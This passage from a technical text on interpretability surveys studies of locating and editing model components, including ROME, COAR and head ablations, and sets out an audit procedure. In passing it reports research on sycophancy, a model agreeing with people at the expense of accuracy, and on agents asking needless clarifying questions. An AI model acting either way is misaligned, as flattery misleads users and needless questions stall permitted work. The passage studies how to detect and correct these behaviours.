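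In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that there was little variation within a layer to predict, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models.

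Another editing task closely matched the tracing experiment, with a noisy input and the original answer as the target. Tracing effects were related to success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing effects to choose the layer.

A new edit can also succeed at a component that had little to do with the original behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 heads. The original researchers had chosen the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and adding simple vectors to these heads worked much better than adding them to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible vectors for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the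 chosen set, and nearly as well as training vectors for all the heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as the larger ones.

A successful edit of this kind shows that a component can influence the output, but not that it normally does. Removal effects measure what a component contributes now, whereas a trained vector can make it contribute something else.

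Later studies found a looser connection between tracing and fact editing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that generate text by filling in masked words. In both kinds, tracing and editing tests identified MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly.

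Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested localized training on a different problem, agents that ask unnecessary questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when the named person has only one draft. In each of five models, they found a layer where shifting the activation along a single direction turned 72% to 100% of these questions into actions.

In Qwen2.5-3B, using this shift while the model ran reduced the number of failures in three tests of 200 scenarios from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The researchers then tried to make the change permanent with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. They trained one version only in the layers around the one they had found, and another in all layers.

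The localized version passed every test in Qwen, while the version trained in all layers dropped too many necessary questions. In Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and OLMo-3-7B, the localized version failed and the version trained in all layers usually passed. In Phi-4, the localized version passed in some runs and failed in others. Zavattari and colleagues had written down two rules for predicting which version would do better, and both rules failed. So a layer that controls a behavior when shifted directly may still be a poor place to train a lasting change.

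Editing a component whose function is known can still cause more side effects than training the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a manual change to one small piece of an MLP's weights, intended to make a model complete every text emoticon as a surprised face. LoRA training with 947 examples achieved the same aim with less effect on other predictions. The manual edit may still suit an auditor who has few examples or needs to explain exactly what changed.

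### Predicting ablations with component modeling

Scores should be more useful when the edit is the same intervention that produced them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, build on this idea with component modeling, which predicts a model's output from a list of ablated components. In the simplest version, each component has one score, and the prediction is a constant plus the scores of the components that remain. Their method, COAR, finds the scores in three steps:

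1. Ablate a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, and record the output.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times.
3. Use linear regression to find the scores that best predict the recorded outputs.

The fraction matters because it determines the state in which the regression measures each component. Suppose an analyst removes each part of the five-part example independently 10% of the time. A part's score is then the average output with the part minus the average output without it:

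| Share of parts removed | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 4.25 | 2.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 9.6 |

As the fraction removed increases, the scores move from near the removal effects to near the restoration effects, and they equal the Banzhaf values at 50%. The regression still can't represent an interaction. With 10% removed, it predicts that removing C and D will lower the output by 5.4, but the output actually falls by 3.

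Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. They ablated new random sets of components, the same size as those used for the regression, then correlated the predicted outputs with the actual ones.

| Model | Components | Ablations for the regression | Conductance | Single gradient | Removing one at a time | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
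| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Each test on ResNet-50 removed 5% of the components, or 1,136 at once. Single removals measure a component's effect in an otherwise intact model, which poorly predicts its effect when more than a thousand others are missing. When the tests removed 10% instead, the correlation fell to 0.10 for single removals and 0.48 for COAR. An auditor should therefore fit the regression to ablations about as large as the planned edit.

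These tests kept the input fixed and set weights to zero. Conductance is meant to divide the effect of changing the input, so its low figures here do not mean that it fails at that task.

To choose an edit, Shah and colleagues compare each component's scores on target examples, where they want to change the output, with its scores on reference examples, where they want to leave it alone:

edit score = (average score on targets − average score on references) ÷ standard error of the difference

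Ablating the components with the most negative edit scores should raise the output on the targets relative to the references. Ablating three of ResNet-50's 22,720 components corrected the model's misclassification of a photograph of a ballpoint pen. When the researchers corrected each misclassified image in the validation set with a separate edit, the median edit lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.2%.

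Larger edits changed the treatment of whole groups of images:

| Problem | Components ablated | Accuracy on the problem cases | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served group, Waterbirds | 210 | 64% to 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Worst-served group, CelebA | 26 | 47% to 85% | Overall accuracy fell by 5% |
| Misleading text added to images, CLIP | 300 | 51% to 89% | No loss on images without the text |

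The researchers chose the CLIP edit using artificial text, but it also worked on photographs of objects with real labels attached, raising accuracy from 54% to 86%. These are some of the best results for editing by attribution, largely because the reference examples help avoid selecting components that every input needs. However, they all come from image models. Shah and colleagues also found that COAR predicts the effects of random ablations in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, but components chosen deliberately may interact more strongly than those chosen at random.

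### Testing groups of heads

A group edit can also be effective and fairly selective in larger models. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They gave the models pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color the object was in the picture or what color it usually is. Using patching, they identified a set of heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, that helped the models answer from general knowledge.

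The researchers then ablated the whole set. When the question was about the usual color, 68% to 96% of answers switched to the color in the picture. When the question was about the picture, only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers changed. The second measurement shows that the edit did not simply damage the models' ability to name colors, although it doesn't test their other abilities.

Adding up the effects of groups of heads can double count, just as adding up the effects of single heads can. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads that exchange information. In several models, it ablates five induction heads, then the rest of their group, then the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered by themselves, the effects of ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. Much of the time, then, breaking either part destroyed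 the same thing, so the two parts were not separate routes to the same result, as backups would be.

Studies can give such results confusing labels. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for attention heads behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to play three characters, one who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval and one who agrees to avoid conflict. Of the 96 heads they ablated one at a time, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times as much for the warm character as for the other two. No head was that specific to either of the other characters.

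They then ablated pairs of heads that matter for the warm character. The effects in the table are KL divergences, which measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The label 22.9 means head 9 in layer 22.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
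| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Redundant |

Jain and colleagues describe the first three heads as a cooperative circuit and 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as backups that can replace each other. Removal results are usually interpreted the opposite way, because removing substitutes together does more damage than their separate effects suggest, while removing components that need each other does less.

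Mutual dependence does not explain the low ratios either, since a pure AND pair has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 0.5 means that ablating both heads changed the output less than ablating the more important one alone. One ablation must have partly undone the other, which could happen if the heads push the output in opposite directions.

The measure could also produce this pattern without any interaction between the heads. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits without interacting, the ratio is about 2 when the shifts are identical, 1 when they are unrelated and 0 when they cancel. All six ratios lie between 0 and 2, so they don't prove that the heads depend on or replace each other. Repeating the tests with a logit difference would help settle the question.

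The effects of larger groups are just as hard to predict from separate scores. For the warm character, the separate effects of the study's six highest-priority heads summed to 0.032, but ablating all six together had an effect of only 0.006. Jain and colleagues suggest that the six heads compensate for one another, but they can't do so when all six are ablated. With ten heads, the joint effect was 0.070, close to the sum of their separate effects, 0.072. Even this was only 4.4% of the effect of disabling the full layer, so an auditor has little reason to expect disabling these heads to stop the behavior. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the replies became more or less sycophantic, which an auditor would need to know before editing.

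### Damage to other tasks

An edit can stop the target behavior simply because it removes something the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five language models, using circuits extracted for six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions. It ablates each task's circuit and measures accuracy on all six tasks. For each task, it then compares the drop in accuracy from ablating that task's circuit with the average drop from ablating the other five.

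| Parts of the circuit | Extra damage from own circuit, integrated attribution patching | Extra damage from own circuit, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Relevance patching, the second method, replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit from layer to layer. Ablating a circuit of whole heads and MLP blocks found by either method damaged other tasks nearly as much as the circuit's own task. These circuits still passed an ordinary test of importance on most tasks, because ablating them did more harm than ablating the same number of random components of the same types.

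The circuits overlap too much to be specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Even when the researchers compared circuits in pairs and ablated only the components exclusive to one of them, the damage to other tasks was usually at least as large as the damage to the target task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

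Neurons allow more selective edits, but choosing which ones to edit is harder. With integrated attribution patching, the components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, compared with 3.9% for neurons. An auditor who selects neurons using a few prompts may therefore miss the ones that matter on the next prompt. Not every neuron circuit was specific to its task either, since ablating the name task's circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged.

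These results are stronger evidence against disabling whole MLP blocks than against editing in general. A block can serve many tasks through different neurons, and changing a few weights or one direction may leave most of those tasks unaffected. The results do show, however, that the size of a component's score does not indicate what else the component does. COAR accounts for this by comparing with reference examples, and an auditor can do the same with any score by subtracting the component's score on tasks the edit should not affect.

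### Which score to use

No score suits all three of the common uses.

| Purpose | Most suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a cause | Removal and restoration effects on the prompt in question, reported together | They do not add up to the output |
| Predicting an edit | The measured effect of that exact edit, or a regression on ablations of similar size if there are too many candidates | The result may not hold for a different edit |
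| Ranking components for review | The larger of the removal and restoration effects, ignoring signs | Components that serve every task will also rank highly |

Someone naming a cause needs both effects because a component may be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Direct contributions are more relevant to the question of which component produced the answer in the normal run. If readers expect percentages, the auditor can add Shapley values, along with the component groupings and interaction terms that affect them.

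A list for review should leave out as little as possible, so it makes sense to keep any component that matters in either experiment. In the five-part example, A scores 4.5 under this rule, B, C and D score 3 each, and E scores 2, so all four interacting parts stay near the top.

### A procedure for an audit

The steps below combine these scores with direct tests.

1. **State the question and the baseline.** The auditor writes down the behavior, the measured output, the list of components, their absent state, and the values of v(none) and v(all). It helps to set the criteria for a successful edit in advance, as Zavattari and colleagues did. They also checked that the unedited model behaved the same in the final tests as it had when they collected their data. This exposed a bug that had made one original model look worse than it was, and so made every edit to it look better.

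2. **Compute removal and restoration effects.** A fast approximation can narrow the search, but the auditor should measure the leading candidates exactly. The candidates should come from both lists. Taking the top two from each list in the five-part example gives C and D from removal and A and B from restoration.

3. **Test the top candidates jointly.** Ten candidates form 45 pairs and 120 trios, so testing them all takes 165 ablations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 trios. The auditor should also ablate random sets of the same size and type, since removing enough of a model will damage almost any behavior. A suitable control may not exist for very large groups. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, one group contained 443 of a model's 1,024 heads, and the closest control shared 222 heads with it and destroyed 90.5% of the ability under study.

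4. **Score the components again after the edit.** A component whose removal effect has grown may now be doing the missing component's work, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The auditor can add it to the edit and repeat the measurement. If the behavior persists but no single removal has an effect, the remaining routes may be perfect substitutes, so the auditor should go back to the restoration effects and test groups.

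5. **Measure side effects.** *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) lists three common tests of an edit: it should produce the intended answer, carry over to other wordings of the same prompt, and stay out of cases where it doesn't belong. The auditor should add unrelated tasks and a check of general ability. Similar behaviors need special attention. After training in all layers, some of the models studied by Zavattari and colleagues began to repeat questions that the user had already answered, which the original models had rarely or never done. An auditor who makes several edits should also retest the earlier ones, because repeated editing can undo them or weaken safety-relevant behavior.

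6. **Report the unassigned remainder.** The report should give the effect of ablating all the listed components together and how much of v(all) − v(none) is left. It should state the joint effects separately, because they can cancel in the total. In the five-part example, an auditor who examined only A, B, C and D could remove A, B and C and report a fall of 8. Removing D as well would change nothing, which leaves 2 of the 10 units unassigned until someone tests E.
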